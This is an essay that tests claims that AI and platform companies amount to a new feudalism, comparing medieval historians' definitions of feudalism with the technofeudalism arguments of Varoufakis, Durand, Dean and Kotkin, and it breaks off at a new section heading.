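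Ganshof deliberately left out the trial. Lords often held courts, but he argued that the bargain with a vassal didn't require them to. His definition also leaves out the peasants, although their grain feeds the knight and his horse. Under that definition, people who pay for a chatbot therefore cannot be serfs of the company that runs it. A closer match would be a bargain between two powerful parties, such as a large company supplying a smaller one with computing power for as long as the smaller one fought its battles.

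The American historian Joseph Strayer argued in 1956 that feudalism was fully developed only where lords held rights of government along with their land. In 1965 he added that private contracts had to supply an essential part of the army. His definition describes what later writers call fragmented sovereignty, in which the powers to judge, tax and use force belong to many private holders instead of one state. Whether AI companies have any of these powers is a separate question from whether they are rich or hard to avoid.

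### Bloch's list

The French historian Marc Bloch wanted a description of the whole society. In *La Société féodale* (1939–40) he listed its main features, which Brown quotes in full:

- a subject peasantry
- fiefs in place of salaries, which nobody could afford to pay
- the supremacy of a class of specialised warriors
- ties of obedience and protection between one man and another, which among warriors took the form of vassalage
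- the break-up of public authority, which led to disorder
- the survival, through all this, of other groups such as the family and the state

Bloch's list shows better than Ganshof's how the parts of feudalism could support one another. Warriors who receive land instead of pay live among the peasants, armed, with no police to restrain them, and soon run the local courts as well.

The list's length is also a weakness, because Bloch did not specify how many of the features a society needs, so a writer can find three of them in the present and ignore the others. The last feature is hardly distinctive, since nearly every society has families. Bloch admitted that no part of Europe became completely feudal, and that feudalism was absent from Scandinavia, Ireland and Frisia (on the North Sea coast).

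### Grain under threat of force

Marxist historians define feudalism by how lords obtained grain. The fullest recent account, *How Did the Feudal Economy Work?* (2021) by the British medievalist Chris Wickham, describes a system with two classes. Peasant families work the land, decide how to farm it and feed themselves from it. Lords take part of what the families produce, under a threat of force that may be only implicit.

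On this account, production requires peasants but not lords. If the knight in the example vanished, the thirty families would bring in the same harvest and eat more of it. A factory owner, by contrast, organises the work and owns the machines, and workers who lose their jobs lose their living. Wickham adds that feudal exploitation was easy to see because peasants watched their own grain leave the village, whereas under capitalism a freely signed wage contract hides the exploitation.

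Lords needed to justify what they took, because everyone could see them taking it and peasants greatly outnumbered them. They claimed to own the land, or to own the peasants' labour because the peasants were unfree, or to be providing protection and justice. Wickham thinks peasants found the claim to own the land the most convincing and the case for taxes and unfreedom the least, judging by what they rebelled against.

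Wickham's definition is extremely broad because it counts taxes as well as rents, so an emperor with paid officials can be a "lord" just as a knight can. By this standard, Roman Gaul and Han China had the same basic economy in 100 CE, and serfdom was one variety of it. In the 1980s, according to Jacobin's *Chris Wickham Revolutionized Our View of the Middle Ages* (2026), he still separated "tributary" societies, whose rulers taxed peasants to pay for a court, a bureaucracy and a salaried army, from "feudal" ones. By 2021 he regarded "tributary" as an equally good name for the whole system.

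Wickham used the word "feudalism" broadly but carefully. He warned readers of the 2021 article that he never meant fiefs and vassals by it. *Wickham on “feudalism”* (2021) notes that in an earlier book, *The Inheritance of Rome*, he put the phrase "feudal revolution" in quotation marks and did not treat medieval Europe as one unified system. He thought peasants all over Europe handed over part of their produce under pressure, but under very different kinds of government.

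Wickham also explained how the balance in this economy slowly shifted towards the peasants. Custom fixed most rents, and lords seldom lived close enough to watch every field. As yields and prices gradually rose, a fixed rent took a smaller share of the harvest. Lords could reverse this shift, but only with an effort. Around the year 1000, newly powerful lords in France began to impose charges for mills, woods and courts by force. Kings did something similar with new taxes in the later Middle Ages, as did the lords of eastern Europe when they tied free peasants to the land.

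This part of the model fits software companies badly. A medieval lord who wanted to collect more had to send men to every village and risk a revolt, but a platform's owner can raise the fee for every seller at once by changing a line in a contract.

Other historians dispute the model. Ghosh (2023), in *Chris Wickham on 'The Economic Logic of Medieval Societies'*, accepts it up to about 1200 but argues that villages then became more unequal and that many poorer villagers depended on markets to live. Wickham had already addressed this in his article. He wrote that plenty of peasants bought, sold and worked for wages, but that the economy remained feudal because most of the surplus still reached the powerful as rent and tax. The disagreement is partly about degree, but it affects the comparison with AI, because if half a village had to buy its bread, the peasant who could live without the lord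 was no longer typical even in the Middle Ages.

### How lawyers built a system

Nobody in the Middle Ages used the word "feudalism". In *The History of the Idea of Lehnswesen* (2017), the historian Susan Reynolds traces the idea of *Lehnswesen*, German for the system of fiefs, back to a quarrel in northern Italy. In 1037 the emperor Conrad II, who was besieging Milan, ruled that the archbishop could not take land away from his armed tenants unless their equals judged that he could. Conrad applied the same rule to everyone who held royal or church land under him. Reynolds thinks he was only confirming a protection free men already had by custom.

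Professional lawyers were just appearing in that part of Italy, and they began to argue about Conrad's ruling. In the twelfth century they compiled a collection of texts on such disputes, now called the *Libri Feudorum*, or *Books of Fiefs*. According to a short history near the beginning, lords first granted fiefs for as long as they pleased, then for life, and finally to a man and his heirs. The writer had no evidence for this and seems to have been guessing. But universities taught the *Libri* together with Roman law, so ambitious students from several countries learned its vocabulary and took it home.

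Sixteenth-century French lawyers wanted to know whether fiefs were originally Roman or Frankish, and accepted the guess as fact. Thomas Craig in Scotland and Henry Spelman in England then used the Italian rules to sort their own countries' records. In the eighteenth century, French writers such as Montesquieu extended the idea from a branch of property law to a whole state of society. Adam Smith used "feudal system" to mean an economy in which lords lived off peasants by force.

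When the French National Assembly abolished the "feudal regime" in 1789, it meant landowners' rights over peasants. As Reynolds points out, these rights had nothing to do with the relationship between lords and their noble vassals. The English word "feudalism" came into use in the nineteenth century with both meanings.

The English legal historian Frederic William Maitland joked about the feudal system in lectures he wrote in 1887 and 1888. If an examiner asked who introduced it into England, he said, one very good answer would be Henry Spelman, who was born almost five hundred years after the Norman Conquest. If asked when it reached its most perfect development, Maitland would answer "about the middle of the last century", meaning around 1750. The system had never been as complete on any medieval estate as in the books of eighteenth-century scholars. Maitland nevertheless went on to define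 feudalism and use the word himself.

### The attack on the word

Like Maitland, other historians could not give up the term. Brown found two English historians who, in 1963, ranked "feudal" and "feudalism" among "the most regrettable coinages ever put into circulation" and then used them throughout their book.

Brown had better arguments against the word than its inconsistent use. Its defenders had compared it with "war" and "agriculture", which are also general terms that cover many different cases. Brown answered that people broadly agree on what a war is and disagree only about the doubtful cases. With feudalism, she argued, each historian picks a few features of a complicated society and calls them essential, so defining the word more carefully will not end the dispute.

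She also thought that the word led historians into bad habits. They described feudalism as a living thing that was born, spread like a virus and died. They ranked countries by how thoroughly "feudalized" they were, with northern France as the standard. Some credited William the Conqueror with a plan to build a feudal system, when he was only trying to hold on to England with whatever methods he knew. Worst of all, they overlooked evidence that did not fit. People who write that AI is "bringing back feudalism" often fall into the same habits, since the phrase lets them avoid naming a company or explaining what it did.

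Her best evidence came from Georges Duby's 1953 study of the Mâconnais, a district in Burgundy. It lay at the edge of the region where textbooks located classic feudalism, so it should have been a good example. Duby found that in the eleventh century private lords held the courts, but most land belonged outright to the people who held it. Fiefs were small, and vassalage mostly formalized existing ties. By the thirteenth century most land belonged to a chain of lords and dependants, but kings and princes had recovered their authority. The district therefore never had fragmented power and widespread fiefs at the same time. When Brown asked Duby how his book differed from Ganshof's, he said there was all the difference in the world between them.

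Brown wanted historians to use "feudal" only for matters to do with fiefs, and to study regions one at a time. A historian who follows the second part of this advice and refuses every general term can describe Burgundy and Norfolk separately but will find it hard to compare them. Duby himself used "feudal" more as he grew older, which Brown reports with some irritation.

Reynolds went further in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994) than Brown, who had distrusted "feudalism" but still trusted the word "fief". Reynolds studied medieval documents from England, France, Germany and Italy, and concluded that fiefs and vassals did not make up a system either.

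Reynolds found that before the twelfth century the Latin word for a fief usually meant a fairly small piece of land, not a nobleman's estate. Most nobles had not received their land from a king and did not think they had. In France, Latin documents rarely mention a "vassal" between the tenth century and the late thirteenth, when lawyers revived the term. In the French of the period, the word meant a brave man, whether or not he had a lord. There were no separate feudal courts, so disputes about fiefs went to whichever court had authority over the area. Reynolds also thought historians' interest in the tie between one man and his lord had distracted them from villages, towns and assemblies, where people acted together.

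Reynolds does not extend her attack to the Marxist definition, which she calls "relatively simple and well attested", because landlords and peasants plainly had opposing interests and landlords had the advantage of running the government. In her view, it shares only a name with the other kind of feudalism. This exemption is useful to anyone who wants to call AI feudal, because the evidence that medieval landlords took a surplus from people who worked for themselves is much stronger than the evidence for oaths, knights and pyramids of vassals.

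### What survives of fiefs and vassals

Reynolds persuaded most English-speaking medievalists, but there are good objections to her case. The German historian Karl Kroeschell pointed out that Emperor Frederick Barbarossa's dispute with the papacy in the 1150s makes sense only if the participants already thought in terms of fiefs. He believed the dispute came too early for the *Libri Feudorum* to have influenced them. In England, only twenty years after the Conquest, Domesday Book described the great estates as held from the king, and in 1166 Henry II had his barons list the knights they owed him. Something close to Ganshof's bargain therefore existed in Norman England, although even there it never supplied most of the king's soldiers.

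These objections suggest that some rulers, especially conquerors with a lot of newly taken land to hand out, used fiefs to raise troops, while their neighbours raised them in other ways. They do not show that feudalism was a system that covered all of Europe.

Economists and political scientists are more willing to use the word. In *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, the economist Mark Koyama describes how feudalism became an "F-word" at historians' conferences, and argues that scholars in other fields need not avoid it. Much of what Brown attacked in 1974, such as ranking countries by how feudal they were, is not something social scientists do today. In *Feudal Political Economy*, Koyama and Desiree Desierto argue that Europe between about 1000 and 1300 had a distinctive system of government, and that "feudal" is a sensible name for it. With Jacob Hall, they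 have applied the idea to Magna Carta, which Joel Kotkin also uses in his comparison with technology companies.

This is a fair answer to Brown, since a writer who states a definition and uses it consistently does not mislead readers, but it is a weaker answer to Reynolds, who denied that the evidence supports the usual definition. Koyama admits that most non-specialists cannot judge Reynolds's argument.

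His favourite example of how the concept can be used is a 2013 study by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, who compared how long rulers reigned in western Europe and in the Islamic world. Until some time in the tenth century, reigns were about equally short in both. After that, western European rulers lasted longer, partly because they were less likely to be overthrown.

In Blaydes and Chaney's explanation, Western kings could not collect enough tax to hire an army, so they relied on landowners who brought their own troops, and they had to bargain with them. Muslim rulers could rely more on slave soldiers brought in from abroad, which left local landowners with little to bargain with. If this is right, the barons' ability to resist a king also made him less likely to be overthrown, perhaps because barons who could negotiate had less reason to overthrow him.

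The difference in reigns is striking, but feudalism may not have caused it. Blaydes and Chaney's account of how feudalism arose relies on White's stirrup theory, which historians had abandoned long before. Primogeniture is a rival explanation. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in 2014 that European monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited the crown, since everyone then knew who came next. Historians are best placed to test Blaydes and Chaney's argument, but according to Koyama, they account for almost none of its 319 citations.

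### Crusader tattoos and wizards' stones

The Middle Ages are in fashion outside universities, as Robert Yusef Rabiee describes in *We Have Always Lived Outside the Castle* (2026). Critics of the rich use "feudalism" as a general insult, while some powerful Americans admire the period or at least like its look. Rabiee's essay, published in Public Books, reviews a book by Jodi Dean, who argues that capitalism is turning into a new feudalism.

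The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, has a tattoo of "Deus Vult" ("God wills it"), which recalls the pope's call for the First Crusade in 1095. The investor Peter Thiel named the surveillance company Palantir after a seeing-stone in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose author, J. R. R. Tolkien, was an Oxford medievalist. Thiel also backed Anduril, a weapons company whose name comes from Tolkien too. Curtis Yarvin, a writer with admirers in the Trump administration, wants to "reboot" American government along the lines of a monarchy.

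Rabiee doubts that any of them know much. He thinks Hegseth's tattoo has more to do with 2015 internet memes than with the history of the Crusades. He also insists that the law and politics behind such gestures have been in continuous use since the Middle Ages, even if the people making them don't realise it.

Most of this is evidence of taste, since a company can have or lack a lord's powers whatever its name is. Yarvin's monarchy isn't especially feudal either, because Strayer's lords prevented kings from running the country like a chief executive. Rabiee does mention one plan that would matter under Strayer's definition, which is for corporations to own whole city-states one day. If the owner of such a city also ran its courts and police, public power would be in private hands.

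### What would make AI feudal

The table lists what each definition would require. Strayer's definition has its own row because writers on AI often have private government in mind rather than fiefs.

| Definition | What would have to be true of AI companies and their users |
|---|---|
| Legal and military (Ganshof) | Free parties, such as smaller companies, would owe an AI company loyalty and service, mainly in the use of force. It would protect them and grant them something to live on, such as computing power, in return for that service. Ordinary users would play no part. |
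| Private government (Strayer) | Many AI companies would each judge, tax and use force against people in their own right, and the state could not easily overrule them. Private contracts would supply an essential part of the armed forces. |
| Whole society (Bloch) | Most of his features would occur together: a subject population of users, access to AI or computing in place of salaries, a ruling group that specialises in force, personal ties of protection and obedience, and a weakened state that has lost much of its authority to the companies. |
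| Marxist (Wickham) | Users or businesses would control their own work and be able to live from it without the company. The company would take part of what they produce because it could, in the end, use force against them, and not because it sold them something they needed or managed their work. |

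## The case for technofeudalism

Most writers who call AI power feudal argue that digital platforms have revived, in a new form, one or two features of medieval life, usually dependence on a lord and income from controlling access to something. They rarely claim that AI power meets every condition in one of these definitions. They disagree about what the new lords own and what should replace them.

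Joel Kotkin and the French economist Cédric Durand each published a book on the idea in 2020. Varoufakis's *Technofeudalism* followed in 2023, and Jodi Dean's *Capital's Grave* in 2025. All except Kotkin write as Marxists, so they ask whether we are entering a new "mode of production", the Marxist term for how a society organises work and who takes the surplus from it.

The media theorist McKenzie Wark had already suggested in *Capital Is Dead* (2019) that capitalism may have given way to something worse. In Wark's account, a new class rules by controlling the "vectors" along which information travels. Dean (2020) starts from Wark's suggestion in *L'era del neofeudalesimo*, the Italian version of an essay on neofeudalism. Varoufakis agrees with Wark that there is a new ruling class, but thinks capital has changed its form rather than died.

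### Machines that change what people want

Varoufakis first drew his evidence from finance. When he announced the end of capitalism in *Techno-Feudalism Is Taking Over* (2021), his clues included share and bond prices, which should move in opposite directions but were rising together. He later explained the link between finance and technofeudalism in an interview with New Left Review. By his count, governments created $35 trillion between 2009 and 2023 to deal with the financial crisis, while austerity gave ordinary firms little reason to invest. He said much of the money went to the large technology companies, which spent it on machines.

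Varoufakis calls machines such as Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, cloud capital. A robot in a car factory helps to make something for sale, which Marx called a commodity, but in Varoufakis's view Alexa produces only the power to change people's behaviour. Jacobin published his latest account, *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, in August 2026, and the newsletter Savage Minds carried a longer version, *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism*.

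In Varoufakis's account, a user first asks Alexa for small favours, such as turning off the lights or suggesting a film, and the software learns from these exchanges what the user likes. Its suggestions improve, and the user starts to trust them. Alexa then recommends a particular product and offers to order it. If the user agrees, Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price, though it had no part in making the product. Varoufakis calls this cut cloud rent. A television advert is also meant to change what people want, but every viewer sees the same one and it cannot adapt to their responses.

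Varoufakis (2025) argues in *Big Tech are the new Soviets* that Amazon is not a market. He compares it to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, except that Amazon serves a private owner. He says shoppers cannot talk to sellers freely or watch what other shoppers do. This is a little overstated, since they can read one another's reviews, though Amazon controls the order in which those appear.

The reviews also matter to his argument because nobody pays the people who write them. A manufacturer has to pay workers to build a tractor, whereas Instagram becomes more valuable to its owner, Meta, each time a user posts a photograph for free. Posting also raises the user's exit cost, meaning what a person or firm loses by leaving, because the photographs and followers stay behind. Varoufakis calls such users cloud serfs. Unlike medieval serfs, they are free to leave, but he thinks this freedom is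 worth little if they would lose too much by leaving.

Pollard (2023) explains in *Review of Technofeudalism* that in Varoufakis's 2023 book, traditional capitalists become "vassal capitalists" who depend on the platforms. Varoufakis calls paid workers managed by algorithms "cloud proles". He says that Uber offers reluctant drivers higher rates until they come to rely on the work and borrow to buy better cars, and then lowers the rates. He also says that agency apps for nurses offer less in the days before a nurse's rent or credit card payment is due. Debt is the strongest part of his case that people cannot leave, since an indebted driver needs money this week and cannot spend a month trying out a rival platform.

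He also denies in the August essay that society is returning to the Middle Ages. Lords lived off land they already held, while technology companies spend trillions on machines and are as driven as Ford or Edison were. He does not think rent is new either, since landlords and monopolists have collected it throughout the history of capitalism.

He also rejects the common claim that data is the new land. He argues that a law giving people full ownership of their data would end any power that came from taking it, so that power cannot have changed the whole economic system. In his view, the ability to steer people is what is new.

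He concedes that whether to call this a break with capitalism is "a matter of judgement, not calculation", and he describes the present economy as both capitalist and technofeudal. He points out that Adam Smith announced a new commercial society in the 1770s, when Britain's feudal sector was still larger than its capitalist one. The comparison supports using a new word before a change is complete, but it does not show that the change will continue, since Smith's readers could not have known that about the change they were living through.

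### Who gets the $100

Suppose a small company makes kettles and sells them for $100 each. Materials and wear on its machines cost $30 a kettle, wages cost $25, and storage and delivery cost $15. If the company sells a kettle through its own website, it makes $30 profit. If it sells through Amazon at a 40% commission, Amazon takes $40 and handles the storage and delivery.

| Who receives the money | Own website | Through Amazon |
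|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of materials and machines | $30 | $30 |
| The kettle company's workers | $25 | $25 |
| Storage and delivery | $15 | $15 |
| The kettle company, as profit | $30 | $5 |
| Amazon, after storage and delivery | $0 | $25 |

Varoufakis counts the whole $40 as cloud rent. Subtracting storage and delivery costs leaves at most $25 of economic rent, and less after paying for Amazon's website and servers. He admits that profit and rent are hard to separate in practice, because they appear in the same column of company accounts.

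The workers earn the same either way. In Marxist terms, they produce a surplus of $30 for their employer, and Amazon then takes most of it. The customers whose reviews helped sell the kettle get nothing. In ZNetwork's *Quantity to Quality*, a reprint of the New Left Review interview, Varoufakis says such commissions leave sellers with almost nothing to reinvest. If that happens to enough companies, they will buy fewer machines and develop fewer products.

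The company may still be better off with Amazon. If it can sell 100 kettles a month on its own and 1,000 through Amazon, its monthly profit rises from $3,000 to $5,000. But if it would lose 900 of those sales by leaving, Amazon could raise its commission further, until staying was only slightly more profitable than leaving. The company's bargaining position depends on whether it can reach those buyers another way.

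A shopping centre can also charge shops high rent for access to customers. Varoufakis argues that Amazon has more control because its software chooses what each person sees, whereas visitors to a shopping centre can look in every window. His most extreme example is the American grocery service Instacart, which he says can charge each customer a different price, so that nobody can compare prices. His claim that every major American retailer now does something similar is much too sweeping, and his main source for Instacart is a documentary.

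### Profit and cloud rent as predator and prey

Varoufakis predicts that cloud rent will eventually bring down both the platforms and the ordinary businesses they depend on. The longer August essay has a mathematical appendix meant to support this prediction.

It begins with simple accounting. Take an industry that spends $60 on machines and materials and $40 on wages, and whose workers produce a surplus of $40. Its profit rate is $40 divided by $100, or 40%. If platforms take $20 of the surplus as cloud rent, the profit rate falls to 20%. The appendix writes this as:

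Profit rate = (surplus ÷ wages − cloud rent ÷ wages) × wages as a share of total spending

Here that is (1 − 0.5) × 0.4, or 0.2.

The appendix then turns to changes over time. It adds a rent rate, which is total cloud rent divided by what the platforms' owners spend on machines and staff. Each rate has a threshold, and two equations connect them:

Change in profit rate = α × (rent rate − rent threshold)

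Change in rent rate = β × (profit threshold − profit rate)

The positive constants α and β determine how fast each rate responds. The profit equation assumes that high cloud rents draw investment out of ordinary industry. In Marx's theory, accumulating machinery lowers the profit rate, so this outflow raises it. The rent equation assumes that when profits are high, the platforms have expanded too far and their returns begin to fall.

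Suppose α and β are both 1, the rent threshold is 20% and the profit threshold is 10%. If the rent rate starts at 16% and the profit rate at 10%, the equations give Varoufakis's four phases:

| Phase | Rent rate | Profit rate | What Varoufakis says is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from 16% to 20% | Falls from 10% to 6% | Platforms grow at the expense of ordinary industry |
| 2 | Rises from 20% to 24% | Rises from 6% to 10% | Both grow |
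| 3 | Falls from 24% to 20% | Rises from 10% to 14% | Platforms have taken so much that demand falls, and ordinary industry recovers ground |
| 4 | Falls from 20% to 16% | Falls from 14% to 10% | Both are in recession |

At the end of the fourth phase, both rates are exactly where they began, and the cycle repeats for ever. The swings never grow or shrink because the equations keep this sum constant: α times the square of the rent rate's distance from its threshold, plus β times the square of the profit rate's distance from its own threshold. The standard predator-prey model also cycles without end, as does the economist Richard Goodwin's 1967 model of wages and employment, which gave Varoufakis the idea of using two linked equations.

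His equations also make profit the predator and cloud rent the prey, the reverse of his story. Predators multiply when prey are plentiful, and prey decline when there are many predators. In the equations, profit grows when rent is high, and rent declines when profit is high. Changing the sign of the profit equation alone does not fix this, because the cycle then disappears and the two rates move ever further apart. Changing the signs of both equations makes cloud rent the predator, but the cycle then runs backwards and still never ends.

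The collapse comes from the added assumption that both thresholds fall towards zero as cloud capital accumulates. This lowers the centre of the cycle but does not make the swings smaller. If the profit threshold in the example slowly fell from 10% to 2%, the profit rate would still swing by about four points each way, between roughly −2% and 6%. Ordinary firms would do worse on average and sometimes make losses, but they would keep recovering. Both rates would settle at zero only if something dampened the swings, and the equations contain no term that does this.

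Varoufakis also doesn't prove that the thresholds fall. He shows that more cloud capital raises the rent rate only if rents grow faster than the platforms' total spending. Suppose a platform spends $90 on machines and $10 on staff. If it increases its machines by 10%, its total spending rises by 9%, so its rents must grow by more than 9%. The smaller the wage bill, the harder this condition is to meet. The condition is correct, but it doesn't include the profit rate, so we can't use it to determine whether the profit threshold falls. He also states the condition backwards in his explanation after the proof. He briefly asserts that the rent threshold falls, but doesn't prove it.

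Varoufakis (2026) makes a better argument in words than in mathematics in *Can we escape AI slavery?*. He reasons that platforms get much of their work from unpaid users, so as platforms take a larger share of income, people have less in wages to spend, and the platforms have fewer sales to take a cut from. This is a plausible limit on cloud rent, though how soon it would take effect depends on what the owners do with the money. If they spend it on data centres, some of it returns as wages for builders and electricians.

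### Durand's digital land

Durand's version concerns the whole economy more than the shopper. He starts from intangible assets, which are valuable things without a physical form, such as software and databases. A shoe company has to make twice as many shoes to double its sales, but a company with a digital map can serve twice as many drivers at little extra cost, and the additional drivers' movements improve the map. The largest company therefore tends to pull further ahead.

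Darcillon (2023), in *Digital Serfs*, finds four kinds of rent in Durand's 2020 book. The map company would earn what Durand calls a differential rent from intangibles, because its costs hardly rise as it grows. It might also collect rent from patents, from a natural monopoly (a business in which one large supplier can undercut several small ones), and from controlling the information systems that others need to innovate. Varoufakis's cloud rent is a narrower category, a charge on sales that a platform steers.

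In *Desborde reaccionario del capitalismo* (Velásquez, 2025), an interview in Spanish, Durand describes the result as the monopolisation of a "digital glebe", a glebe being the land to which a serf was bound. The digital glebe includes data, algorithms, data centres and cables, and the skills needed to run them. He calls these means of coordination, because people, companies and even states increasingly use them to organise what they do together. Unlike Varoufakis, he compares control over data to control over land. The places where companies first collect data are scarce, so whoever gets there early can shut others out.

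Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, accepts the medieval comparison only in part. He uses the historian Guy Bois's short definition of a feudal economy, which, like Wickham's, combines independent small producers with a lord's levy backed by force. He says the present is the opposite of an economy of independent small producers, because work has never been so interconnected. But he sees something like the lord's levy in the technology companies, which combine economic and political power and grow by extending what they control. He calls this predation and believes it is displacing production as the main way to make money.

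Durand cites weak ordinary investment as evidence. Private investment beyond what is needed to replace worn-out equipment fell sharply in the euro area, Britain and the United States after the 2008 financial crisis and had not recovered by 2024. Growth in output per hour has been slowing since the mid-1990s. Durand argues that the digital tribute lowers other companies' profits, so they invest less. He accepts that technology companies invest enormous sums, but replies that feudal lords also spent heavily, on castles and wars against one another.

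The figures fit his account but don't show that platforms caused the decline. The slowdown in productivity began well before most of the platforms he blames existed; Facebook, for example, was founded in 2004. Durand himself lists inequality, finance, foreign competition and government policy as other causes. His investment figures also end before most of the spending on AI data centres. A more direct test would be whether investment fell more in industries that sell mainly through platforms than in similar industries that do not.

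Durand does not think technology made this outcome inevitable. He says China is on a different path because the Communist Party still controls its technology companies, while the Trump administration has removed obstacles to American ones. He would also rather put Google under public control or strict regulation than break it up, because its maps, email and search improve one another. This follows from his account of intangible assets. If size makes the service better, several smaller Googles would each be worse and might need more advertising.

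His new book, *Beyond Techno-Feudalism*, develops that programme. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in *New Book by Cédric Durand on Cyber-Ecosocialism and Ecological Planning* (INDEP, 2026), he argues that society can use the same digital tools for democratic and ecological planning.

### Dean's servants and private courts

Dean, an American political theorist, is more interested than Durand or Varoufakis in law and in the kinds of work people do. Her 2020 essay describes fragmented sovereignty, new lords and serfs, a division between protected cities and neglected hinterlands, and a widespread sense of coming disaster. The hinterlands lose industries and public services but still supply the cities with food, labour and space. Towns that provide land and water for data centres but get few permanent jobs would fit this description.

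In a 2022 article for New Left Review, Dean cites confidentiality agreements, clauses that stop people from working for a competitor, and compulsory arbitration, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, as examples of fragmented sovereignty. A driver who clicks "accept" on such terms agrees to rules written by the company and, often, to a private process for disputing them. These arrangements resemble Strayer's private government more closely than anything in Varoufakis's theory of rent does.

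These private powers still depend on the state, since arbitration clauses bind people only because public courts enforce them. Dean mentions that in February 2021 a London court rejected Uber's claim that its drivers were independent contractors. A medieval lord who judged his own villagers seldom faced that kind of interference.

Dean's account of Uber is otherwise the best short description of how a platform creates dependence. Uber doesn't buy cars, and in her view it doesn't buy labour either, because passengers pay for the ride. It puts itself between drivers and passengers so that they cannot find each other without it, and takes a cut. The driver's car becomes a tool for making money for someone else, while the driver pays for repairs and the loan. She argues that drivers now depend on the market for a living and on Uber for access to it.

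She also explains that such companies reach that position because investors give a start-up billions to subsidise fares and pay drivers extra until taxi firms fail, and the company then raises its charges. Dean concludes that capital has become a weapon of conquest, used to destroy competitors rather than to make better or cheaper goods. But selling at a loss is also an old way to enter a market, and it works only if customers cannot switch once prices go up.

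Many of the new jobs are in personal services such as driving, delivering and cleaning, which is why Dean writes of servants. She does not claim that medieval relations are coming back. A serf depended on a particular lord, while a delivery rider depends on an algorithm and may never meet anyone from the company. Her claim is harder to refute because, as *Rentier capitalism, technofascism and the destruction of the commons* notes, she calls her feudal terms analogies, and both she and Durand speak of a "tendency".

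### Kotkin's shrinking middle class

Kotkin uses much of the same vocabulary to defend capitalism. In *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020), he compares the owners of technology companies to the medieval nobility, and compares the academics, journalists and officials who shape opinion to the clergy. Below them, he argues, a middle class of homeowners and small business owners is in decline. He fears that many of their children will own nothing and spend their lives working for the rich as assistants, trainers, nannies, cooks and cleaners.

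Kotkin and Dean therefore agree about the servants but disagree about the remedy. Dean wants to replace private ownership of the economy. According to her summary, Kotkin wants subsidies and lighter regulation for industries that employ many people and support the traditional American way of life. He takes feudalism to mean the loss of widespread property ownership, so he wants more people to own property.

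Durand and Kotkin also disagree about the politics of the new lords. The description of Durand's new book calls technology billionaires the main backers of the far right. In the October 2026 spiked column that compared them to King John's barons, Kotkin writes that the industry still leans towards the Democrats, and that employees of leading AI firms had given Democrats $2 million that year, almost ten times what they gave Republicans. Both can be partly right, since billionaires and their employees may support different parties, but employee donations are weak evidence of the politics of the people who direct the companies.

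Kotkin's version is the easiest to test with ordinary statistics, such as rates of home ownership and self-employment. It also has the weakest connection to AI, because house prices, planning rules and inheritance can all reduce the number of young homeowners without technology companies playing any part.

### What AI changes in each version

For Varoufakis, AI is the latest kind of cloud capital, and its effect depends on how companies use it. He distinguishes AI sold by subscription from AI that steers behaviour. Someone who pays a monthly fee for help with reports or code is buying a commodity, as a newspaper subscriber does. He regards this business as ordinary capitalism and expects it to fail for many companies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that he considers as good as ChatGPT. He also argues that the cost of large models rises exponentially while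 subscription income rises roughly linearly.

Varoufakis thinks lasting power will come from the second use. An assistant such as Alexa, running on a modern AI model, could remember years of conversations, keep its user company and judge how far it could push a recommendation. He expects users to become so attached that switching to a rival would feel more like a divorce than like trying another online shop. The company that owns the assistant could then collect a share of whatever the assistant persuaded users to buy. He thinks companies that sell AI only as a product will have to enter this business or fail.

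The two uses can occur in one conversation. A subscriber might ask an assistant to shorten a report and then ask which kettle to buy. The developer has little reason to favour a particular kettle if it earns only the subscription fee, but if the seller also pays it $40, it has a reason to recommend whichever kettle earns it the most. Who pays for the recommendation therefore matters more than whether the company charges a subscription. An assistant that worked only for its user could weaken Amazon by comparing prices across every shop.

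This part of his case is mostly a forecast, and he supports it with examples rather than measurements of how much AI changes what people buy. It may also fail the test he uses to dismiss data as the new land. He wants governments to begin by requiring interoperability, which would make rival services work together so that users could switch without losing their contacts or history. If such a law made it easy to change assistants, much of the power he describes would disappear, and by his own test that power would not amount to a new economic system. He could reply that users would still be emotionally attached to their old assistant, even if they could move their records to another company.

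Varoufakis also believes the new owners need an ideology to justify their position, as neoliberalism did for financiers. He calls it "techlordism" in *Palantir and the New Order* (2026). The August essay describes it as a belief in a continuum between humans and AI, which its followers use to defend replacing workers and bringing technology companies into every part of the state.

Durand pays more attention to the buildings and networks behind AI. He describes the current boom as a race for "the equipment of capture", meaning data centres, satellite networks and marketplaces for cloud services. Once most data and much of everyday business pass through them, their owners can charge for access and see what everyone else is doing. As generative AI takes over more intellectual work, he fears that people will lose the ability to think and act without it. On this view, subscribing to an AI model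 can make people dependent on it even if it never recommends a purchase.

He also worries that governments may be unable to regulate a supplier if officials can no longer run a tax office or plan an operation without its systems. He points to Palantir's growing number of federal contracts and to executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who joined a US Army advisory body while keeping their jobs. Kotkin shares this worry but thinks AI mainly strengthens owners who were already in charge.

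Wark's book and Dean's two essays predate ChatGPT and are mainly about information networks and platforms. Dean's account of Uber could still apply to AI assistants if people began to use them as their main way of finding plumbers, lawyers and hotels. An assistant's owner would then stand between the plumber and the customer, without having to employ the plumber or own any tools.

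## The case that AI power is still capitalist power

Supermarkets stand between farmers and shoppers, much as an AI assistant might one day stand between plumbers and their customers. A chain decides which brands to stock, and a farmer who loses its order may not find another buyer before the crop spoils. French farmers were already protesting against this power in the 1960s, as Alex Hochuli points out in *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism* (American Affairs, 2025), a review of the books by Varoufakis, Durand and Dean.

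Hochuli is one of several writers, mostly on the left, who think that AI companies are familiar capitalist firms. The companies invest, compete and seek profit, and capitalist firms have long done most of the things for which AI companies are now called feudal lords. Komlosy, whose review accepted Varoufakis's diagnosis but not his term for it, remarks that there are data centres and profits behind the cloud. These writers are at least as critical of the companies as Varoufakis is.

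### Was capitalism ever clean?

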